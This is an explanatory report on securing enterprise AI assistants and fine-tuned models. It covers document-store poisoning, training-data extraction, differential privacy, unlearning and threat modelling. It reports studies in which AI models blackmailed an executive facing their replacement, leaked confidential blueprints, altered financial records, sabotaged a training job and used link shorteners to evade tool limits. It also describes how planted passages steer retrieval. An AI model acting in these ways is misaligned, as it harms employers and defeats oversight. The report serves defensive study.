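Other agents have also worked around obstacles, as PocketOS's did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting past restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but a firm should not assume that an agent will stop when it gets an error message.

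### Poisoning the document store

An agent can follow its instructions correctly and still do harm if the documents it relies on are false. An attacker can poison a document with just a false statement, such as a new bank account number for a supplier, whereas prompt injection requires a document that contains instructions.

Employees, suppliers and customers can often add text to a document store. A stranger can add passages to a vector database left open to the internet, as UpGuard demonstrated on its test system. The flaw in McKinsey's assistant would also have let an intruder rewrite the assistant's standing instructions.

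A planted passage has to rank highly in the search and then lead the model to the false answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, uses one part of the passage to resemble the expected question, so that its embedding is a close match, and another part to support the false answer. If employees regularly ask which account to use for a certain supplier, a planted notice could repeat that question and then state that the supplier has changed banks.

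Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in collections of millions of passages, and the model gave the wrong answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. The attacker needed to know what somebody would ask and be able to add text to the collection, and one long document could supply all five passages. The model normally read the five best matches, so the planted passages could be the only evidence it received.

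The 90% figure comes from questions about public knowledge put to models that are now old, so it is not a forecast for an office assistant in 2026. A newer model may be better at spotting a conflict between two sources, but it has little chance of spotting a false statement that nothing else in its context window contradicts. Limiting who can add documents and showing each document's author and date both help. For anything that leads to a payment, the agent should take bank details from the firm's controlled supplier record and ignore any found by searching.

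### Could the model act like a malicious insider?

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model with access to a company's email might act against the company even if no outsider had taken control of the model. Its paper *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations with 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval.

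In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace Alex and was having an affair. In the leak scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked for confidential defence blueprints. Researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether its assigned goal, such as serving American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction. The table gives figures for six of the models, each based on 100 runs.

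| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When Alex faced neither pressure, no model resorted to blackmail, and Llama 4 Maverick was responsible for the only leak. Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced both behaviours but did not eliminate them. With both pressures present, the instructions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

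The scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. Researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and removed honest alternatives such as appealing to the board. They also placed the affair close to the news of the replacement, which may have prompted the models to treat blackmail as the expected next step. The percentages are therefore a very poor guide to how often an email assistant would blackmail somebody in a real office. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the results.

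Yet recognising a test does not seem to be the only reason the models misbehaved. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

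The leak scenario is more relevant to most firms than the blackmail scenario. The models had no proof that the request came from the rival company, and a real attacker could easily send a similar email.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on the original test. But training on examples close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

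Lynch and colleagues also tried new scenarios on models available in summer 2026. In one, a company founder asked an agent on his laptop to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 instead sent the founder's private information to his lawyer or investors without permission. An agent could harm a firm by destroying records for a dishonest manager or by exposing an honest one after misreading the accounts.

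In another scenario, agents received evidence that their employer had published a misleading safety result. The models sent confidential information outside the company in only nine of 260 runs, and no model did so in more than three of its 20 runs. In 11 of 20 runs of a third scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training job it had objected to.

The researchers were also deliberately looking for bad behaviour in these tests, and they fitted the details to particular models, so the results are a poor way to rank developers. By the study's statistical method, a model with no failures in only 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

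### Limits that work whatever the cause

Crane argues that instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard. His case supports this, as do the Replit deletion and Anthropic's tests of direct instructions. A firm needs software limits that the agent cannot change, and the most useful ones work whether a thief, a planted document or the model itself causes the harm.

An agent that only analyses data can work on a read-only copy, so that it cannot delete live data. It can still leak whatever the copy contains, so the firm should leave out any fields the task does not need. The copy also goes out of date, and the firm has another set of data to protect.

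Agents that write and test software need an environment separate from production. PocketOS had one, but a single token gave access to both. The agent should have no production credentials, including any in old files on a developer's computer. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets users choose which projects to include. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab is too optimistic in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

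A person should approve any step that can't be reversed, such as making a payment, permanently deleting data or emailing an outsider. The request should describe the effect in plain words, because a tired engineer is more likely to notice the danger in "delete the live bookings database" than in a volume's ID number. It should also reach the person through a channel the agent can't use. Crane suggests having the person type the volume's name to confirm, but that isn't enough on its own because an agent can type the name too. People are also more likely to read approval requests if they receive them only for irreversible steps.

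Some steps can be made reversible instead of requiring approval. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which is likely when a whole database disappears but much less likely when an agent changes one line in a ledger. For small changes, the firm needs a history of earlier versions and a record of who or what made each change. That history would also help the firm remove a planted document and find the decisions that relied on it.

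Backups should be kept where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, and some should be old enough to predate a change that went unnoticed for months. Before giving an agent permission to change live data, the firm should test restoring a backup and time it. PocketOS waited about three days for its full records, but its customers had people arriving to collect cars the next morning. Backups also cannot undo a data leak like the one that affected Drift's customers.

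## What can be recovered from a model trained on the data?

Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the firm's text more probable, and the finished weights can hold details of particular records as well as general patterns of wording. In the earlier cases, by contrast, the firm's data stayed outside the model, in documents, logs and databases that software could search, withhold or delete.

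Suppose the buyer's firm fine-tunes a model on its old supplier contracts and disputes to draft new contracts in the house style. With retrieval, the software could show passages from a dispute file to a lawyer and withhold them from the buyer. After fine-tuning, both query the same weights. The firm can deny someone access to the whole model, but it has no reliable way to withhold only what the model learned from one file. A vendor that trains on its users' chats has the same problem, with many more people able to query the model.

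### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) stresses that extraction requires memorisation, but that people cannot extract everything a model has memorised.

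Text that a model has memorised can be hard to extract, partly because somebody has to find a prompt that brings it out. Developers also train chatbots to behave like assistants, which makes them less likely to continue a passage from their training data but doesn't remove the passage from the model. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public API and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles that the model had learned earlier.

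Membership inference tests whether a known record was in the training data, much like the membership test on a document store. The attacker checks whether the model predicts the record unusually well, and gets no new text from the test. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites research by Hayes and colleagues in which a record's vulnerability to membership inference did not directly correlate with its risk of extraction. A firm that tests only for membership could therefore protect the wrong records.

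Researchers can also report an extraction that never happened. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model can produce shorter phrases by chance. Cooper criticises a study that reported fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books. The study counted matches of only five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages that the models were supposed to recall. A firm could make the same mistake if it put a customer's name in a test prompt and counted the model's repetition of the name as an extraction.

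A phone number is much shorter than 37 words, but a model is very unlikely to produce all its digits by chance. For short secrets like this, a fairer test is whether the model produces the value more often after training on it.

### How often does a secret have to appear?

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and varied how often each appeared. The rest of the data was 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging how two sentences relate, and listing the personal details in a text. They trained four open models on this data, each with one to two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

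Each planted value followed a passage from its source record. After training, the researchers gave the model that passage and counted an extraction if the value appeared in the answer. The attacker in this test can send prompts but cannot see the weights or the training data. For values that appeared f times, the extraction rate is:

E(f) = (values extracted at frequency f) / (values tested at frequency f)

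The table shows the average over three training runs without any privacy protection.

| Model | Once | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

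At ten repetitions, the researchers extracted more than half of the values from Llama and Gemma 2. Gemma 3 reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and VaultGemma never did. The columns contain different values, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 values at every frequency. Extraction rose from zero at one appearance to 36% at five and 98% at 50, which confirms that repetition itself increased extraction.

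Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with differential privacy, which protects its original training data but not the data a customer adds later, so its result is not a reason to treat it as safe. In a separate set of runs, with training settings chosen to suit each model's tasks, Noor and colleagues extracted from VaultGemma 95.8% of the values that had appeared ten times. From Gemma 3 they extracted about 30% of the values that had appeared only once, although this varied widely between runs. A firm's training settings can matter as much as its choice of model, and the first column of the table does not show that a value is safe if it appears only once.

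The experiment made the attack easier by training the models to complete these exact passages and giving the attacker the words just before each secret. Some real attackers would know those words too. For example, if a hospital trains a model on its original reports and shares copies with the names blacked out, anyone with a copy has the text around each missing name.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether names could be recovered from a model fine-tuned on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The model learned to write a follow-up plan for each patient, so names appeared in the documents it read but not in the answers it was trained to give. When prompted with the 50 tokens before a name, a one-billion-parameter model gave the right name once before fine-tuning and once after.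 When the prompt also included the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, though both totals covered only 15 different names.

How often a name appeared in these hospital records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Noor and colleagues repeated whole passages word for word, whereas a name in hospital records recurs in many different sentences, which may explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Szep and colleagues suspect that context and usefulness to the task matter more than frequency. Names in document headers were among the most common, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was about ten times higher.

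A firm should still remove exact copies, such as email signatures and forwarded threads, before training. But it can't assume the remaining details are safe just because each one is rare.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. The usual method works as follows:

1. For each example, the software calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model's performance on that example.

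2. If the gradient exceeds a set length, the software scales it down to that length. This is clipping, and it stops one unusual record from pulling the weights very far.

3. The software adds up the clipped gradients for a batch of examples and then adds random noise, which makes any single record's contribution hard to distinguish.

4. It updates the weights and repeats the process, keeping a running total of how much privacy the training has used up.

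The total is called ε (epsilon). Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example. For any set S of possible finished models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The last term, δ, is a small extra allowance that Noor and colleagues set at 0.00001. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If both were zero, including the example would make no difference to the result. At ε = 5, including it could make some results up to about 148 (e^5) times as likely.

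Noor and colleagues extracted none of the 800 values from any of the four models trained at ε = 5, in any of three training runs. Ten random attempts at each value also failed. They also extracted nothing at the weaker setting of ε = 8, but they tested it at only three frequencies.

These results are much better than the mathematics guarantees. A factor of 148 is a loose limit, and it applies to a single example. If a phone number appears in 50 examples, their combined effective ε is 50 times as large, which makes the limit meaningless. The zero at 50 repetitions has therefore been shown only for these models and attacks, and a stronger attack might recover something. Bhatt and colleagues see the same problem with company secrets, which often run through many related documents. Protecting a whole group of documents takes far more noise, which they think would reduce performance too much for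 practical use.

Clipping alone reduces performance only slightly, but it does not reliably prevent extraction. With Llama, it cut extraction from 64.4% to 2.2% at ten repetitions, but at 50 the researchers still recovered every value. With Gemma 3, clipping raised extraction at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Adding noise made the models noticeably worse at their tasks. The table shows their accuracy after ordinary training and after training with differential privacy at ε = 5.

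| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence-pair task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Part of the loss came from using the same settings for every kind of training, which made the comparison fair but did not suit differential privacy. With settings chosen for each model, Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on news and 8 on sentence pairs, and the researchers still extracted nothing at ε = 5.

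On the hospital records, Szep and colleagues found that the method reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, more than any other method they tried. But it was harder to use on these records because training was unstable and the results varied a lot from one run to the next.

### Penalising what only one record can explain

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example in the same way, so it also interferes with the general patterns that a firm wants the model to learn. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these patterns from memorised details. They split the training data into random halves and train a model on each. Both models can learn wording that is common across the data, but a particular patient's diagnosis appears in only one half, so only one model can memorise it.

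For each token x_t and the text before it, x_<t, they calculate a score called the target reference advantage (TRA):

TRA_t = log p_θ(x_t | x_<t) − log p_ref(x_t | x_<t)

p_θ is the probability from the model being checked, and p_ref is the probability from the reference model, which was trained on the other half of the data. If the first model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. If both models give the next word of a stock phrase a probability of 0.9, the score is zero.

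The researchers used this score and three others to study what raises memorisation. Their data included student essays with real contact details, invented job applications, and clinical cases to which they had added invented patient identifiers. In the clinical test, they trained a model to diagnose cases from their descriptions. They then gave it the identifier alone, so it could answer correctly only from memory or by guessing.

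Memorisation increased with longer training, higher learning rates and smaller datasets, and when the model could not infer the answer from the rest of the record. In one test, the answer was a reference number that followed a hidden rule. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers, but it memorised more of them when the rule was too hard to learn.

Developers often stop training when the model no longer improves on text held back for testing. This early stopping removed much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare secrets. In another test, the researchers mixed job applications that had random four-digit answers into a set of 2,000. Because the numbers were random, the model could only memorise them. Learning from the ordinary applications kept improving its average score for several more rounds of training, which gave it more chances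 to memorise the numbers. When applications with random answers made up 1% of the data, the model memorised the numbers far more strongly than a model trained on those applications alone.

Much the same is true of an email address in an otherwise predictable essay. The average score depends mostly on the ordinary text, so it is very weak evidence of whether the model has memorised the address.

The researchers' remedy is to penalise any token whose TRA score rises above a threshold c. For each token, the training software tries to minimise:

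−log p_θ(x_t | x_<t) + w × max(0, TRA_t − c)

The first part is the ordinary aim of making the training text more probable. The second part is a penalty that is zero for any token below the threshold, so most of the training continues as usual. Above the threshold, w controls how strongly the penalty opposes the ordinary aim. At w = 1 the two cancel out, and at higher values the training pushes the token's probability back down. This method does not require anyone to label the sensitive text in advance.

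In tests on essays and clinical cases with one-billion-parameter models, the penalty removed most of the memorisation with little loss of performance. Differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when it also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. That loss is much larger than Noor and colleagues found with Gemma 2, but similar to their result for VaultGemma.

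The two studies used different models, data, training settings and performance measures, so it is hard to tell what caused the gap. A firm considering differential privacy should measure how much it reduces performance on the firm's own task before ruling it out.

The penalty comes with no mathematical guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it. The finished model learns from only half the data, though it still did better than models trained on all the data with other defences. In the main version, the reference model trains without the penalty and may memorise its own half, so the firm would need to guard or delete that model afterwards.

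### Do these results apply to larger models?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion parameters and found that size had no consistent effect on memorisation when they stopped training early. Larger models did memorise more when training went on too long.

Szep and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage from the larger ones. With the first-letter prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produced 83 correct names before fine-tuning and 48 afterwards. The hospital's records are private, so the model probably guessed the 83 names from context rather than recalling them from the records. Simple counts of correct names are therefore hard to interpret, especially for larger models, which guess better.

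Large models can memorise a lot of text. Cooper and other researchers extracted a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book, more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B. Text from such a famous book probably appeared many times in the training data, so this is weak evidence about whether a contract that appears once in a fine-tuning set could be recovered.

Exact repetition and long training will probably raise the risk in other models too, and differential privacy will probably lower it. The specific thresholds will probably differ, since they varied so much even among four small models. A firm can measure the risk for its own model by planting invented phone numbers in the training data at several frequencies, then trying to extract them before anyone else gets access.

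That test would not catch every leak. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model trained on personnel files could reveal a confidential pay policy without repeating any sentence from the files. An output filter would probably miss this too.

### Who may use the trained model?

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on measuring memorisation at all. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. If T is the set of training documents, U is the set of users and A(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, the condition is:

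U ⊆ A(d) for every d in T

This resembles the recipient rule for retrieval, but it covers the whole training set at once. Even if the model reproduced every document in full, its users would see only what they could already have read.

If a firm trained one model on all its documents, the rule might bar everyone from using it. The firm has to choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model. Suppose it has four documents and three employees, A, B and C. All three may read D1, a staff handbook. Only A and B may read D2 and D3, both supplier contracts, and only A may read D4, a pay review. The table counts one link for each pairing of a user with a training document they may read.

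| Users of the model | Documents it can train on | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | D1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| A and B | D1, D2 and D3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A | D1, D2, D3 and D4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The method chooses the model with the most links, which here is the one for A and B. For each distinct access list, the software collects the documents that everyone on the list may read. It then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents, and multiplies the number of users by the number of documents. Checking every combination would take too long in a large firm, but this shortcut often works well because a few access lists usually cover most of the files.

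The model with the most links is not always the most useful, because a thousand old newsletters that everyone can read would count for more than the 20 contracts the purchasing team needs. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important documents or users more weight. A firm that already knows who needs the model can also start with those people and train it on every document they are all allowed to read.

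Like the recipient rule, this one protects data only as well as the permissions it relies on, and those can change after training. If B moves to another department and loses access to D2, the firm has to take the model away from B or train a new one without D2.

The model's users can also pass on what it writes. If A uses it to draft an email to C, the draft might contain terms from a supplier's contract. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the rule to everyone in the exchange, so any exchange that includes an outsider has to use a general model that wasn't trained on company data.

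Microsoft's fine-tuning product based on this approach, Copilot Tuning, automatically leaves out files that the user groups chosen for the model cannot open, and suggests other groups that would allow it to include more files. Microsoft still advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data".

### Can a firm delete data from a trained model?

Deleting a document from SharePoint does not change a model that has learned from it. The reliable way to remove the document's influence is to delete the model and train a new one without it. Microsoft tells Copilot Tuning customers that they must retrain if someone whose data they used makes a valid deletion request under European data protection law or similar rules.

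Fine-tuning through this service takes between a few hours and several days, according to Microsoft. That is manageable for an occasional request but not for several a week. The firm also needs a record of which documents went into which model so that it knows what to retrain.

The training files are another copy of the data to deal with. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice about the public preview, Copilot Tuning works from a snapshot of SharePoint content that does not update automatically. Microsoft may keep the data used for tuning for up to two years unless someone deletes it sooner. A firm that retrained from a snapshot taken before a record was deleted would put that record back into the model.

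Instead of fully retraining a model, a developer can try unlearning, which means training the existing model a little further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted information. Szep and colleagues tested a method called UnDial, which lowers the model's scores for the tokens it should forget and otherwise keeps its output close to the original. They found that UnDial and another method applied after fine-tuning generally gave more consistent results than differential privacy.

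The test applied UnDial to one set of names and measured leakage of different names. It therefore shows whether the model produces fewer names in general, which is useful, but not whether the model has lost a particular patient's name.

A model that stops producing a secret may still hold it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. They then had each model guess some addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it rated most likely. This increased the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points, even though they supplied no correct addresses for the fine-tuning. In one comparison, the fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the pairs, but had no effect on a matching model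 that had never seen them.

The attack requires fine-tuning the model, so it is a greater danger when a firm publishes its weights or somebody steals them. Work email addresses also tend to follow a pattern, and the attack was much weaker on random pairings. It was also much weaker after deliberate unlearning, but Li and colleagues cite other research in which later fine-tuning brought back information that unlearning seemed to have removed. Unlearning may be a reasonable stopgap while a firm trains a clean replacement, but it does not guarantee that the data has been deleted.

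### When does a model count as personal data?

In Europe, a firm's legal duties depend partly on whether the model itself holds personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives national regulators a test for this. They should treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
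- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to recover personal data from it, taking into account the time and money involved and the technology available. If the model is not anonymous, data protection law applies to it as well as to the original records. A model designed to give out personal details from its training data cannot be considered anonymous.

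Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. A model trained on data from 10,000 patients would fail if it readily revealed one patient's diagnosis, even if it protected the other 9,999. Rare secrets are therefore especially important, and early stopping protects them least.

Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, because fewer people can attack it. They should still consider what would happen if the model were leaked or stolen. A filter on the model's answers makes it harder to obtain data through queries, but it does not stop somebody who has copied the weights.

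The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Finding no extraction at ε = 5 would therefore help a firm's case but not settle it. A regulator can also examine how the firm selected and cleaned its training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and what records it kept. If the firm cannot show that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the firm has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

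The test covers only personal data. A model could pass it and still reveal a supplier's prices or an unannounced merger, so a firm that trains on such material has to control who can use the model even if no regulator requires it.

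## How does a threat model record where the model sits?

A threat model needs more than one entry for location. A firm can rent servers for the model, keep its documents with Microsoft and send debugging traces to a third company, and any of the three could expose the same text. The location can also change between stages of a project. ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, gives the example of training a model in a public cloud and then running it on the organisation's premises. The threat model has to record who runs each part of the system and under whose identity that part reads data.

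### Drawing up the threat model

Suppose an invented firm has 1,000 staff and 2,000 sensitive documents. Its assistant runs in a private cloud, answers questions from the documents and reads employees' email to draft replies. The firm could build its threat model in six steps:

1. List what needs protecting. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* also starts here. For each sensitive document, somebody who knows the content writes down who should read it. Copying the names from the access control list would hide any oversharing.

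2. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for each movement of data and the name of the company that runs each end. ANSSI tells organisations to include users' questions and the model's answers, which may be as sensitive as the documents.

3. Mark the identity that each part uses to read data. Two searches can look the same on the drawing, yet one can reach far more if it runs under a service account.

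4. List the derived copies and the outbound channels, including those that software creates without anyone asking, such as caches and image requests.

5. Name the adversaries. This firm might choose a curious employee, an outsider who can send email, an intruder with stolen credentials and an administrator at the cloud company. The model itself also belongs on the list.

6. Follow the arrows for each adversary, and write down what they could read or change and what would stop them.

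The table shows part of the result.

| Part | Who runs it | Identity it reads under | Copies it keeps | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing software | Firm, on rented servers | Service account that can open all 2,000 documents | Passages and embeddings | None intended |
| Search | Firm, on rented servers | The employee asking | Cached results | None intended |
| Model | Firm, on rented servers | None of its own | Text in memory while it answers | Whatever the surrounding software sends |
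| Chat window | Employee's browser | The employee | Chat history | Images and links |
| Email connector | Firm's mail provider | The employee | Drafts | Messages to outsiders |
| Debugging tool | Another outside company | Any developer with a login | Full context windows | The tool's own website |

The employee's permissions limit the search, but not the index or the debugging tool. The last row also shows that the firm has an outside provider to assess, even though it runs the model itself.

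The drawing can miss parts of the system. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) warns that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, which makes an inventory hard to keep up to date. For example, if the firm's mail program gains a button that summarises messages, the firm has a second assistant with its own data flows.

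Megas and colleagues give data-flow maps their top priority and suggest sorting network traffic into four groups: from people inside the organisation, from its ordinary automatic programs, from its AI tools, and from outside. Separating out the AI tools' traffic helps detect leaks. An employee's browser may contact hundreds of unfamiliar sites in a day, so one more would go unnoticed, but an assistant that only searches internal documents does not need to contact any.

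### The model as an untrusted party

NCC Group's method, which nccdavid calls Models-As-Threat-Actors, begins with a simple drawing. A server holds protected data behind an internal interface. Users send requests through a separate public interface, and the model connects to both. The analyst then works through what an attacker might want from the model:

- to read or change data that the public interface would refuse
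- to alter the answers that other users get
- to corrupt the model through its training data
- to take something the model already holds, such as a password in its standing instructions

For each goal, the analyst assumes the attacker can control what the model does and lists everything the model can reach. If the firm would not give an attacker something on the list, it should either keep it from the model or protect it with a check outside the model. A prompt that tells the model to keep a secret doesn't count as a check. A second model that watches the first doesn't count either; nccdavid regards it as a useful extra but too weak to rely on. The internal interface needs the same login and permission checks as a public one, because anyone who can steer the model can in effect use the interface.

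Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024) reports similar principles from that industry group. Decisions about who may do what should always happen outside the model, and designers should assume that prompt injection is always possible.

The level of trust depends on whose text the model reads. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* likewise argues that the functions available to a model should change with the data in its prompt.

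In the invented firm, an assistant that reads only staff documents deserves about as much trust as the least trustworthy employee who can edit them. Once it opens an email from a stranger, it deserves no more trust than the stranger. The email connector therefore lowers the trust that the whole assistant deserves, even though nobody has changed the model, the servers or the permissions.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from searching the firm's files while it reads a supplier's message. nccdavid describes a design that recovers some of the lost usefulness by splitting the work between two models, much as CaMeL does. One model has tools and leaves a placeholder in its answer. The other summarises the outsider's text, and ordinary software later replaces the placeholder with that summary. This works well for summarising product reviews, but not for comparing a supplier's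 offer with the firm's internal prices, because one model has to see both.

The method also reveals outbound channels that a quick drawing would miss. nccdavid describes "oracle attacks", in which an attacker never sees the model's text but learns something from a yes-or-no result. Suppose the firm lets its assistant accept or decline meeting invitations by itself. An outsider who could steer those decisions would get one yes-or-no answer from each invitation. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to find a price to the nearest thousand pounds in a range of about a million. The threat model should therefore list the calendar as an outbound channel, even though no document leaves through it.

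### What the official guidance says about placement

Security agencies disagree about how much the location matters. ANSSI gives the most explicit advice. Its guide requires hosting that matches the sensitivity of the data, in both training and use. For public clouds, ANSSI recommends a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification if the data is sensitive, the business depends heavily on the system or the users are not trusted. It also recommends that the AI system not share graphics processors with other business applications.

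The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, instead gives one list of ten practices for systems "whether running on premises or in the cloud". They include encrypting data, classifying it and tracking where it came from. The two approaches are compatible, since data needs encryption wherever it is. But the list does not specify which practices a cloud customer must carry out and which it can leave to the provider, and anyone writing a threat model has to establish that.

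David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not discuss where the model sits. That omission is reasonable in a post about prompt injection, because a planted email also works against a model hosted on the firm's own premises. The post defines the worst case as whatever would happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, a test that applies in any location. If the organisation could not tolerate that outcome, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

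ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) have also written a joint paper on "zero trust", a security approach in which no part of a system trusts another by default. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the advice as limiting access rights, making the system's decisions transparent and keeping critical ones under human supervision. The paper concentrates on the application around the model and prescribes no particular technology, according to Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a Colombian university's catalogue entry. The paper should therefore be more useful for reviewing an assistant's permissions than for choosing where to run it.

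Sources disagree most about models run by outside providers. ANSSI says staff must not send sensitive data to third-party services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. FINOS's *Information Leaked To Hosted Model*, written for banks, treats a hosted model as a "two-way trust boundary", meaning that the bank cannot fully trust either what it sends or what it receives. But it distinguishes free services from business ones, which typically offer private connections and do not train on customers' data.

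FINOS's distinction fits current contracts better. ANSSI wrote in April 2024 that most services used customers' data to improve their models, but contracts for business accounts no longer normally allow this. ANSSI's other reason still holds, because a customer doesn't control the service and cannot fully check what happens inside it.

ANSSI recommends training a model only on material that its users are already allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues have a similar rule for fine-tuned models.

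The agencies also differ on how to treat a model's answers. The NSA says output should generally have the same classification as the input, rather than relying on separate guardrails. ANSSI recommends filters that check each answer for sensitive details. Suppose an answer draws on nine public pages and one board paper. Under the NSA approach, the answer is as secret as the board paper, even if it repeats nothing from that paper. A filter would let a harmless answer through, but it could also miss a disguised secret, as with Alice's meeting date. The NSA approach is safer, though employees may start ignoring the labels if most of the answers they get are marked secret.

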